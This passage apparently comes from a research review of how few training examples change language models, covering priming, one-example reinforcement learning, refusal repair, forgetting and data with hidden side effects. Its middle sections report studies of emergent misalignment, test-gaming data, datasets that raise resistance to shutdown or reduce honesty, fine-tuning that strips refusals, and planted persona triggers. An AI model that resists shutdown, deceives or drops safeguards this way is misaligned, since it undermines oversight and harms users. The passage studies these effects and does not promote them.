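Howard and Whitaker then tested the idea by changing the learning rate. They trained the model on the same questions in the same order twice, raising the rate during the first tenth of each pass and gradually lowering it afterwards. In the second pass, the training loss fell sharply when the model reached questions it had first seen at a high learning rate. Near the end, on questions it had first seen at a low rate, the loss rose, which they had never observed at a reasonable learning rate. This fits the gradient-overlap rule, under which the effect of one exposure grows with the learning rate.

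Howard and Whitaker did not train matching models with individual questions left out, so this is weaker evidence than a counterfactual. But it comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and it suggests that the effect of one exposure can last longer than a full pass through the data. The drop of about 0.3 was several times the 0.04 nats in Speck and Shepard's experiment, but I wouldn't read much into that ratio, since picking the right answer to a question is quite different from predicting a page of prose.

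A lower loss also doesn't mean that the model can use what it has learned. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, models with 4 and 27 billion weights learned a new fact only at a high dose, and mostly in the form used in training.

### What repeated exposure does

Sun and colleagues used much higher doses and looked for effects outside the trained text. They chose twelve keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods, and had a language model write 110 short texts for each, 1,320 in all. The texts ranged from true facts through false encyclopedia entries to scrambled words. They trained on each text in a separate run, filling the other seven rows of each batch from an ordinary instruction dataset or from Wikipedia.

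The text about joy and vermilion starts with a false claim about hurricanes and mentions the color only at the end. After training on it, a model used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. According to one completion, polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

Because the priming score is a ratio of probabilities, it can be high for a word that remains rare. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but users will still hardly ever see the word. Sun and colleagues therefore also had the models generate text, and found that keywords with higher scores did appear more often. In some cases the keyword replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence.

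A text about a color affected other statements about colors much more than openings about countries or jobs. When Sun and colleagues trained on two texts with different themes at once, each caused about as much priming as it had alone.

Priming also occurred when the repetitions were spaced out. The researchers inserted a text once every *K* batches, with *K* ranging from 1 to 50, and the relationship between a keyword's initial probability and its priming score held across that range. Three spaced presentations were enough to show this relationship, so a text that appears three times in an operator's data, perhaps because several users pasted in the same article, could plausibly cause priming if the batches are small.

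### Predicting which texts will spread

Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of a text that they could measure before training, including its length, its readability and the model's average loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Learning the text usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The same pattern appeared in the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama model families.

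This is more convincing than a simple correlation across unrelated texts because all 110 texts for a keyword shared the same test openings, and therefore the same probabilities before training. One text about vermilion couldn't score higher than another merely because "vermilion" had started out less probable in its test.

It's less clear why the threshold exists. The size of the first gradient step doesn't explain it, since the error is nearly as large for a fairly unlikely token as for a very unlikely one. But the total change needed to learn a token is larger when the token is more surprising. Raising a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 increases its log probability by about 11.5 nats, compared with only 2.3 when starting from 1 in 10. If a fixed share of this increase spilled over into other contexts, more surprising text would cause more priming.

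Sun and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking memorization and priming over the first five gradient steps. The two rose together in PaLM-2, as the explanation predicts, but not in Llama or Gemma, even though both of those models showed the same relationship between surprise and priming. The researchers say they still do not know the mechanism. An operator can use the keyword's probability as a warning sign, but has no theory for predicting when it will fail.

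They also put each text in the prompt, introduced as a true story, without changing the weights. The relationship between surprise and priming was then much weaker, although it remained visible for a few keywords such as "electrician". So putting a text in the prompt can affect a model differently from training on it, and not only in how long the effect lasts.

### Two ways to reduce priming

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making it less surprising should reduce the priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with stepping-stone rewriting, which keeps a text's claim but leads up to the keyword with related words. For example, one original text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as a bright red-orange, then names the color. This makes "vermilion" more probable and spreads the surprise over several words.

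They applied the method to the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of this drop may come from choosing the worst cases, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But plain rewording and a list of the claim's consequences reduced priming less in PaLM-2, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

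The other remedy adjusts the weights after training. Sun and colleagues calculated how much each weight had changed over the 20 batches, reset the 8% that had changed most to their old values, and left the rest as trained. In PaLM-2 this cut the priming score by a median of 96%, while memorization remained largely intact. The reduction was about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. PaLM-2 did not get worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

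The researchers found this method by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had preserved both memorization and priming, as earlier work on pruning would suggest. Keeping the next-largest 15% instead reduced priming, so they tried discarding only the largest changes. Removing the top 4% had only a mild effect. Nobody has explained why the largest changes matter so much more for priming than for memorization.

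The right percentage may also vary between models. The earlier paper *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that removing the largest 20% of the changes caused by a false fact eliminated the model's recall of that fact. It used a different model and training schedule, but its result suggests that an operator would have to tune the cutoff carefully. Twenty batches are also too few to show how much discarding the largest changes would harm learning in a long update full of useful examples.

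### How long a repeated text lasts

The 2025 priming experiments tested each model when the insertions ended, so they provide little evidence of how long the effects last. The 2024 study followed false facts through later training. Sun and colleagues mostly used a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights and batches of only two examples, one of which they replaced with a paragraph that contradicted common knowledge. They used five false facts, each in up to 200 different wordings.

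Forgetting was rapid at first and then leveled off. After as few as 10 presentations, the model could still predict some of the paragraph's keywords 10,000 steps later. When a false fact appeared only once every 1,200 batches, the model's predictions of its keywords improved with each presentation, and most of each gain lasted until the next. This result comes closer to showing that the effect of a single exposure can last, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because later presentations reinforced the earlier ones.

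How long the effect lasted also depended on the kind of text. False but coherent claims lasted longest, which is a concern if training data contains misinformation. Paragraphs that used the same keywords in an ordinary way faded much faster, and so did scrambled versions. Speck and Shepard found no such difference between their true and invented passages. But they had only one passage of each kind, and their model had barely begun to learn what was normal, so the invented passage about a pianist may have been no less predictable to it than the true one about a drummer.

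In this study, Sun and colleagues also found a remedy that looks like the opposite of the later one. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the weight changes and discarded the rest, which almost erased the false fact and left the main training largely unaffected. The two remedies probably differ because the false fact was a small part of each 500 steps, so most of the largest changes came from the main task. In the priming experiments, the text was in every batch, and its own changes were probably among the largest. A rule that removes an unwanted text under one training schedule might therefore preserve it under another.

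In other settings, models can retain text for a long time after heavy exposure to it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined models that were further pretrained on medical text and then fine-tuned. Up to 87% of the content they memorized during the further pretraining was still memorized after fine-tuning. That maximum is for whole collections of text, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular passage would be retained.

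### Evidence from newer models

PaLM-2, the first Gemma models and the Llama model in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024. No one seems to have directly repeated the priming experiment on current models, and the closest newer work trains on many facts at once. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts left out of training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar ones. When the researchers removed the unfamiliar facts from the training data, accuracy held steady. This supports the idea that new information causes more spillover than familiar information, but the experiment measured wrong answers in general, not the spread of a particular word.

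The effect also depends on the training method. *MedKIT* (2026) compared ordinary continued training on medical knowledge with methods that insert a fact by calculating a direct change to the weights. Continued training did mild damage to neighboring facts, and the direct methods did much more. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) added facts to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than the one in the priming study, and got their best results by mixing new facts with known ones. Neither result shows whether the 0.001 threshold still holds, so an automatic filter should not be built around that number without testing it on the model in question.

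### Why the results differ

The three main experiments differed in almost every setting that affects the size or duration of an effect.

| | Single-exposure study (2026) | Priming study (2025) | False-fact study (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-2 design, trained from scratch | PaLM-2, Gemma, Llama | PaLM with 8 billion weights |
| Rows per batch | 256 | 8 | 2 |
| Exposures | 1 | 20 to 40, or spaced | 10 to 200, or spaced |
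| Learning rate | 0.0006 at the exposure | 0.00005 | 0.00005 in the main task |
| Later training | 50 steps, then about 9,300 | None | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Measurement | Average over the passage | Keyword in other contexts | Keywords in the trained text |

The earlier comparison put the priming study's dose at 640 to 1,280 times Speck and Shepard's, but it left out the learning rate, and theirs was twelve times as high. If we multiply the dose by the learning rate, as the rule for plain gradient descent suggests, the gap shrinks to between about 50 and 110 times, or about eight times for three spaced presentations. These figures are rough, because both groups used versions of Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and the same learning rate can have different effects in different models. Still, they suggest that the two experiments differ less than the exposure counts imply.

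The measurements also differ, because Speck and Shepard averaged the loss over all 194 tokens, while Sun and colleagues tracked one surprising word. If a single word went from a probability of 1 in 100,000 to near certainty and nothing else changed, the average over 194 tokens would improve by only 0.06 nats. An average of 0.04 could therefore hide a large change in one word. Speck and Shepard found that the gain was about a third larger on words that carry content, but they did not test whether "Gizmo" or "Harrington" had become more likely in unrelated contexts. Whether a single exposure can cause priming is still unknown.

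Comparing step counts can also mislead when batch sizes differ this much. If the examples in the 2024 study averaged 200 tokens, its 10,000 later steps covered about 4 million tokens, less than the 13 million that Speck and Shepard's models processed in the first fifty steps after the exposure. Measured by summed learning rates instead, those 10,000 steps amount to about a sixth of Speck and Shepard's remaining training. By either measure, the false facts were followed by much less training than the Harrington passage was by the end of its run.

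## Can one or a few examples shift a whole skill or disposition?

The experiments described so far taught models facts and then looked for those facts, or words from them, in later answers. Other experiments changed something broader, such as how well a model solves mathematics problems, whether it refuses dangerous requests, or which century its answers seem to come from. None of them did so with a single exposure. The researchers either repeated one example at least ten times or used a set of examples that pushed the model in the same direction.

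### One problem and a million answers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem, and its score on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, more than doubled. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, nearly the same as the 35.9% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems instead.

The problem was about geometry, but scores rose in every branch of mathematics that MATH500 covers. In algebra, for example, the score rose from 37.1% to 89.5%. The model also improved on easy school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered that score to 42.2%. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too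 hard.

The model solved its one training problem, in geometry, nearly every time before step 100, yet its average on the six tests still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,800 steps, its reasoning on the training problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of nonsense in several languages. When the model was trained on a different problem, its reasoning on that problem broke down in the same way, but its answers to test questions stayed readable and mostly correct.

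This is possible because the model keeps writing new answers, in a group of eight for each of the 128 copies of the problem. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group contributes no reward signal because there is nothing to compare. But even when the model is right 99% of the time, about 8% of groups, or roughly ten per step, will contain at least one mistake and so carry a signal. Each of those groups contains eight different pieces of reasoning, and the update can strengthen habits that are useful elsewhere, such as setting out the equation first or stating a final answer clearly.

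Each step also included eight updates to the weights, so 2,000 steps totaled 16,000 updates. A bonus for varied answers also helped. Test scores improved little after about step 150 in a run that used a different problem and no bonus.

### How much of the gain was new ability?

Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model often failed to give a final answer in the required form, and about 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition. Training on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail raised the score from 36.0% to 72.8%. To test how much the form of the answers mattered, Wang and colleagues used the same problem but rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong. The score still rose to 65.4%, a gain about four-fifths as large.

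The remaining seven points are harder to attribute to format. The only step of the sail problem that the untrained model found difficult was the last one, finding the cube root of 2,048. Training on that calculation alone raised the score to 65.4%, no better than rewarding the format. The full problem, with its several steps of reasoning, evidently contributed to the additional gain.

A larger 7-billion-weight model in the same family scored 51.0% before training on the sail problem and 79.2% after. When the researchers instead put the problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, the score rose to 75.4% without any change to the weights. So the model already had most of the ability before training, and one worked example was enough to elicit it.

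To find the limits of one-example training, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for 300 steps on a single mathematics problem or logic puzzle. They compared the results with training on a full set. The tests included SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, and the Operation tasks from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark.

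| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Training on one example helped when the model could already find a right answer within several tries. It could help even when the model scored low on the first try, as Qwen did on the Operation tasks. When right answers were rare even after many tries, only the full training set helped.

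Qwen may have seen some of the mathematics tests before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time. But it never did this with the Operation tasks, where its gain was even larger, so leaked test questions can't fully explain its gains.

The logic result needs care because the model never solved the selected puzzle at first. Without right answers there was no reward signal, so the training could hardly have worked. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, which the models initially solved between one and five times in 16 attempts. Both models soon solved these puzzles reliably and got better at other puzzles of the same type, but not at other types. One example can apparently strengthen a narrow skill that is weak at first. The broad gains appeared only where the model was already capable, which supports Wu and colleagues' view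 that the example mostly brings out existing ability.

### Restoring refusals with one example

Fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired this damage with one additional example. The example paired a question about getting around security checks with a short refusal, and the models trained on it for ten passes. The table gives the share of unsafe requests that three open models fulfilled before harmful fine-tuning, after it, and after the repair.

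| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked on Llama 2 and GPT-4.1, but the researchers had to use ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer. So repair with a single example was shown on four of the five models.

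All three models in the table ended up fulfilling fewer unsafe requests than they had originally, so the example did more than undo the damage. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the models had not started refusing everything. But the tests Zhang and colleagues list don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model would be most likely to refuse.

An algorithm picked the example from 256 candidates, but the choice was not critical. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the share of requests Llama 2 fulfilled to 95.2%. Training on any one of three general refusals cut that share to 0.3% or less. Refusals about a single topic worked less well, but even the weakest, about malware, cut it to 16.4%. This sensitivity is also a danger, because training on a single prompt can weaken refusals in many models.

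Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to the gradient being concentrated in a few directions. For each table of weights, they split the gradient into independent directions and ranked them by strength. Although the tables had thousands of rows, the strongest 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. The directions for a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with those for the average of many refusals, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. If refusals on different subjects push the weights in nearly the same few directions, training on one refusal can have much the same effect as training on many.

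The first of these measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because any short example gives a concentrated gradient, whatever it is about. Within one weight table, the gradient from a single text can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens. The overlap between refusals is more informative, although some of it may come from shared wording, since refusals tend to start alike. The best evidence is that Zhang and colleagues restored the original level of safety by changing the weights along only 20 directions. Those changes may still affect other behavior, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that safe and useful behavior overlap.

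### Small sets that change a model's character

Fine-tuning can also cause broad changes that the researchers did not intend, unlike those in the experiments above. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The original experiment, which Jan Betley also led, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. Training on 500 of the examples, repeated to keep the number of steps the same, had a weaker effect.

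Betley, Cocola and colleagues later showed that training on a harmless narrow behavior can also change a model's behavior more broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states. In another experiment, a model that had learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers call this weird generalization and regard emergent misalignment as one case of it.

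Part of their explanation is that a 19th-century speaker is much more likely than a modern assistant to give only archaic names. If the assistant would give an archaic name a tenth of the time and the 19th-century speaker nine-tenths of the time, each archaic answer multiplies the odds in favor of the 19th-century speaker by nine. If those odds start at a million to one against, they are still very long after one archaic answer, but seven in a row make the 19th-century speaker more likely than the assistant.

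This doesn't explain why the change spread beyond birds. A model that was old-fashioned only about birds would fit the training data just as well. Betley and colleagues suggest that the general behavior is easier to learn, since GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by people from the 19th century and none by people who wrote that way only when naming birds. They also mention an experiment with harmful medical advice, in which a model needed larger weight changes to learn the narrow behavior than to learn the broad one equally well. They present this as an explanation after the fact and have no general method for predicting how a new dataset will change a model.

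Real models need far more than seven examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) repeated the bird experiment with two small open models, using 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and got an archaic name. After training on these alone, the models showed a 19th-century persona in at most 10.0% of their answers to general questions from Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names, the share rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in the other, but it stayed low when the user had a different name.

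They also cut the archaic names for the second model from 600 to 100, keeping the total number of examples and training steps the same. The share fell from 77.3% to 7.7%, so a sixth of the examples produced only a tenth of the effect. Clarke and colleagues found their automated judge lenient, so these differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

It may seem odd that adding modern names strengthened the old-fashioned persona. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every request is about birds and every user is Michael, the model can't tell which of the two goes with the archaic answers. Training then tends to link the persona to the bird question, so it doesn't appear in general conversation. The modern examples show that bird questions from other people get ordinary answers, which leaves Michael as the explanation. (A later section covers such planted triggers, called backdoors.)

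Clarke and colleagues found the same thing with misbehavior. They trained a model on 970 examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction to do so. Under that same instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with ordinary answers the model had given under a normal instruction, the share rose to 15.7%. An example's counterfactual effect therefore depends on the rest of the training data. An engineer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

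### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

A dataset of archaic bird names would look strange to anyone who read it, but datasets that look ordinary can also change a model's behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such datasets. They mention a real case in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem Anthropic discovered only after release.

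The search found 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and answers each, covering eight target behaviors, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and behaving as if in the 19th century. One dataset contained everyday questions with no connection to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

All the datasets came from tests on one small model with 1.7 billion weights. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the target behavior in all five. This suggests that the effects depend largely on the data rather than on a quirk of one model. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, only 53% raised the behavior in all five.

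People had trouble predicting the effects. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine-learning researchers some of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviors each would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviors, so a random guess was right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 86%. But much of the AI model's score came from often guessing "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning made the fine-tuned model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with standard disclaimers. Some of these side effects may therefore come from fine-tuning in general and have little to do with the content of the examples.

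We can't infer from these results how often a random set of 150 examples has a hidden effect, because the search kept only the sets that worked. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained again on the same data. Still, the search found at least 517 datasets for every behavior tested, so such data can't be very rare.

### How weak signals add up

An example can push a model slightly toward a behavior without mentioning it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, measure this push by comparing how likely a response is with and without an instruction to show the behavior:

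score = log P(response | instruction, prompt) − log P(response | prompt)

A positive score means the instruction would make the response more likely. If the instruction is "You really love owls", the response "I love owls" gets a high score. Most responses have nothing to do with owls and score close to zero, but rarely exactly zero. Training on many responses with small positive scores should make the model behave a little as if it had received the instruction.

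To see why the number of examples matters, suppose the scores in a dataset average 0.01 but vary randomly by about 0.1. For one example, the random part is ten times as large as the push. Over 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 100, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 10. A reader who checked the examples one by one would find nothing, even though their total clearly pointed toward owls.

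Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, state the assumptions behind this argument. They assume that the log-probability of a response is roughly the dot product of two lists of about 10,000 numbers each, one for the instruction and one for the prompt with its response. They also assume that fine-tuning mainly changes the list used when there is no instruction. Under these assumptions, the effects of the examples add, much as they do in the gradient-overlap rule.

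Aden-Ali and colleagues started with a dataset of preferred and rejected answers that contained no Spanish. They kept the pairs in which instructing a model to answer in Spanish would most shift it toward the preferred answer. A model trained on those pairs began to answer in Spanish. They also made models favor particular animals and take on the persona of an evil ruler.

The researchers chose these examples deliberately, and in unselected data many of the small pushes would cancel out. But an operator's data could lean one way without anyone planning it, for instance if a single model with an unusual trait wrote all the answers. In an earlier experiment on subliminal learning, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too.

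The simple theory leaves out some important factors. In the version by Clarke and colleagues, a model instructed to speak German wrote the lists, and a second model trained on them picked up the habit with an optimizer related to Adam, but not with plain gradient descent. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect their selection method to work less well on ordinary prompts and answers, which are often less varied than preference data. When Ye and colleagues tried it on such data for eight behaviors, only four of the resulting datasets passed their tests.

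### Does the model have to know the behavior already?

Together, these findings suggest that a small training signal can shift a broad behavior if the model already represents that behavior compactly. Training then only has to make the model use that representation, which takes less change than building one from nothing.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) directly supports the first half of this explanation. The researchers tested whether giving two open models new knowledge changed the effect of later training. They first trained the models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style.

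The models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three such characters and both models, the behavior left out of the second round of training appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions. It appeared in no answers after training on only the documents or only the questions and answers. Teaching one of the models a different but similar style, such as explaining science like a teacher, brought out the hidden behavior in at most 10% of answers. So the spread depended on a specific link the model had already learned, not just on fine-tuning in general.

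One set of documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Although no single document linked the style to whisky, training on the style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers. An operator could therefore train on harmless examples and bring out a behavior that neither those examples nor the model's earlier answers had shown. The section on release checks covers tests for such changes.

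Hahm and colleagues used 1,000 examples to bring out each behavior, so their experiment shows that earlier knowledge matters but not that a handful of examples is enough when a model has it. The evidence for the second half of the explanation, that the representation must be compact, is weaker and consists mainly of the 20-direction repair and the finding that narrow bad medical advice took larger weight changes to learn than the broad kind. Zhang and colleagues worked only with models that had once refused unsafe requests, so they couldn't show that one example would fail on a model that had never learned to refuse.

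Already having the behavior is clearly not enough by itself. The models in the bird experiment had presumably been trained on plenty of text about the 19th century, since adding modern bird names was enough to bring the persona out. But training on 600 archaic names alone barely changed them.

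## When does learning something new damage what the model already knew?

A model can lose old knowledge while it learns something new. Researchers call a sharp loss catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting depends on how the new example's gradient relates to the old item's gradient, and on whether the old item is still in the training data.

### The addition experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in their 1989 paper *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve a one, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. The network learned the twos facts easily, but after a single pass through them it could no longer answer the ones facts reliably. At first it also got worse at 1 + 2 and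 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

In the two-weight model from earlier, learning to output 0 for the input (1, 1) also cut the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 0.5. Suppose the original output for (1, 0) was correct, so that (1, 0) stands for an old fact and (1, 1) for a new one. The model could have fit both facts, because the weights (1, −1) give 1 for the old input and 0 for the new one. Gradient descent did not reach those weights because nothing in the training data penalized the change to the old answer.

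Training alternately on the two inputs solves the problem. If each step fully corrects the error on one input, the error on the old fact after each new-fact step is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the weights approach (1, −1).

For one small step, the gradient-overlap rule gives

change in old item's loss ≈ −η × (gradient of old item's loss · gradient of new example's loss)

Training on new data raises the loss on an old item when their gradients oppose each other. If the old item is still in the training data, its higher loss gives it a larger gradient, which counteracts the damage. Otherwise, the damage can continue for as long as the new data's gradients oppose the old item's.

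The rule can also miss damage. A perfectly learned item has a gradient of zero, so the rule predicts no harm when applied before training. The opposing gradient appears only after the model's answer has started to change.

Training a large language model on one subject can still severely damage its performance on another. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training on medical exam questions cut a Qwen3 model's score on school mathematics by 32.5 points. Training only on the examples with moderate gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points. However, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than research on continual learning would suggest. One likely reason is that developers usually train on broad mixtures of data, whereas many experiments train on one narrow task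 at a time.

### Suppressed or erased?

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge behind the right one. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated wrong answers from lost knowledge using an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. Each 16-token sequence started as a single symbol, which four levels of rules expanded. In the main experiment, every symbol could expand in six equivalent ways. The researchers trained small models on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The other three no longer appeared, but nothing in the new data marked them as wrong.

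The missing rules' share of the generated text quickly fell from about half to almost zero. To test whether the models could still interpret these rules, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the context with a missing one that meant the same thing. The models' internal states barely changed, and their predictions stayed accurate. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

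Experiments with three learning rates suggest that different processes cause the two losses. The time to suppress the behavior was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time before the understanding eroded was proportional to 1/η². Steps in a consistent direction produce the first pattern, and steps in random directions produce the second. With Adam, each step has a size of roughly η, so *t* steps in the same direction cover a distance of about η*t*, but *t* steps in random directions cover only about η√*t*.

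A learning rate ten times lower therefore needs ten times as many steps to change the behavior and a hundred times as many to erode the understanding. By the time the behavior has changed equally, the understanding has eroded only a tenth as much. However, a lower learning rate does not reduce the spillover from gradient overlap once the model has fully learned an example.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural language. They trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps. If French text returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered its French immediately, but afterwards it relearned the language much less readily. Two larger models that write code showed the same separation only in some cases,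 so the evidence for models of practical size is still limited.

A model can recover some forgotten facts without being trained on them again. In Palit, Draye and colleagues' *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a small model learned biographies of two groups of invented people. Each group's details, such as hometowns and employers, came from lists that didn't overlap with the other group's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from the second group's lists. Its recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered although those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

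Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that all the facts share. The new answers have something in common, so learning them moves the internal states of old and new facts alike toward those answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse, leaving only the slow decline.

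Palit and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. After learning random facts about invented people, the model recovered some of the old facts it had stopped recalling, but it did not after learning who made various real products. They suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight table restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

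An operator who tests a model halfway through an update could mistake a temporary collapse in performance for permanent damage, though users would still get wrong answers if the model were released at that point. Suppression is also a safety risk, because a dangerous ability that a model no longer shows may be easy to bring back.

### Forecasting which answers will break

An operator who could predict which old answers a new example would damage could protect those answers during the update. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to make this prediction. They took language models with 0.4 to 3 billion weights and trained each on questions it had gotten wrong, one at a time. Each correction took 30 gradient steps on the same example, or 100 when only the last layer was trainable. They then checked 3,600 examples from the models' earlier training.

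The damage was hard to guess from the text. Correcting one model's answer to a question about research methods in public relations made it fail to recognize that two questions about losing weight quickly meant the same thing. The correction had lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates". This made no difference to the public relations question, where neither word was a plausible answer, but part of the change carried over to the weight-loss example and reversed the order of its top two answers.

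Jin and Ren compared three ways to forecast which old examples a correction would damage. The simplest flagged old examples that earlier corrections had often damaged, regardless of the new example. The second used the model's existing internal states to estimate how learning the new example would affect each old one. It applied a version of the gradient-overlap rule that is exact for one small step if only the last layer changes. The third was trained on past corrections to predict which pairs of examples interfere, and also took into account how often each old example had been damaged.

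The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that were forgotten with the share of forgotten examples that were flagged. A perfect forecast scores 100.

| Model and trained weights | Past frequency | Overlap rule | Learned forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, last layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |
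| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 43.0 |

The overlap rule worked fairly well when only the last layer changed and poorly otherwise. The learned forecast always beat the simple frequency count, but only by two or three points on the FLAN-T5 models in the table. Much of the predictable forgetting in those models depended on which old examples were easily forgotten. On BART0, the learned forecast's score fell from 75.1 to about 50 when the new errors came from unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

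Jin and Ren (2024) extended the work to newer models and much more data in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured the damage to about 140,000 pretraining documents. Because they measured the effect of whole tasks, the results don't apply directly to single examples. A simple formula, multiplying the harmfulness of the task by the fragility of the document, explained more than half of the variation in damage. Adding two more terms of the same kind raised this to at least 69%. The same number of terms explained less in the newer OLMo 2 models, so forgetting may be getting harder to predict.

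Jin and Ren forecast the damage from a new task by measuring it on 30 documents or examples and estimating the rest from the patterns of earlier tasks, much as a film service predicts ratings. On an instruction-tuned model, the best F1 score was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. The scores were about 43 to 44 on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

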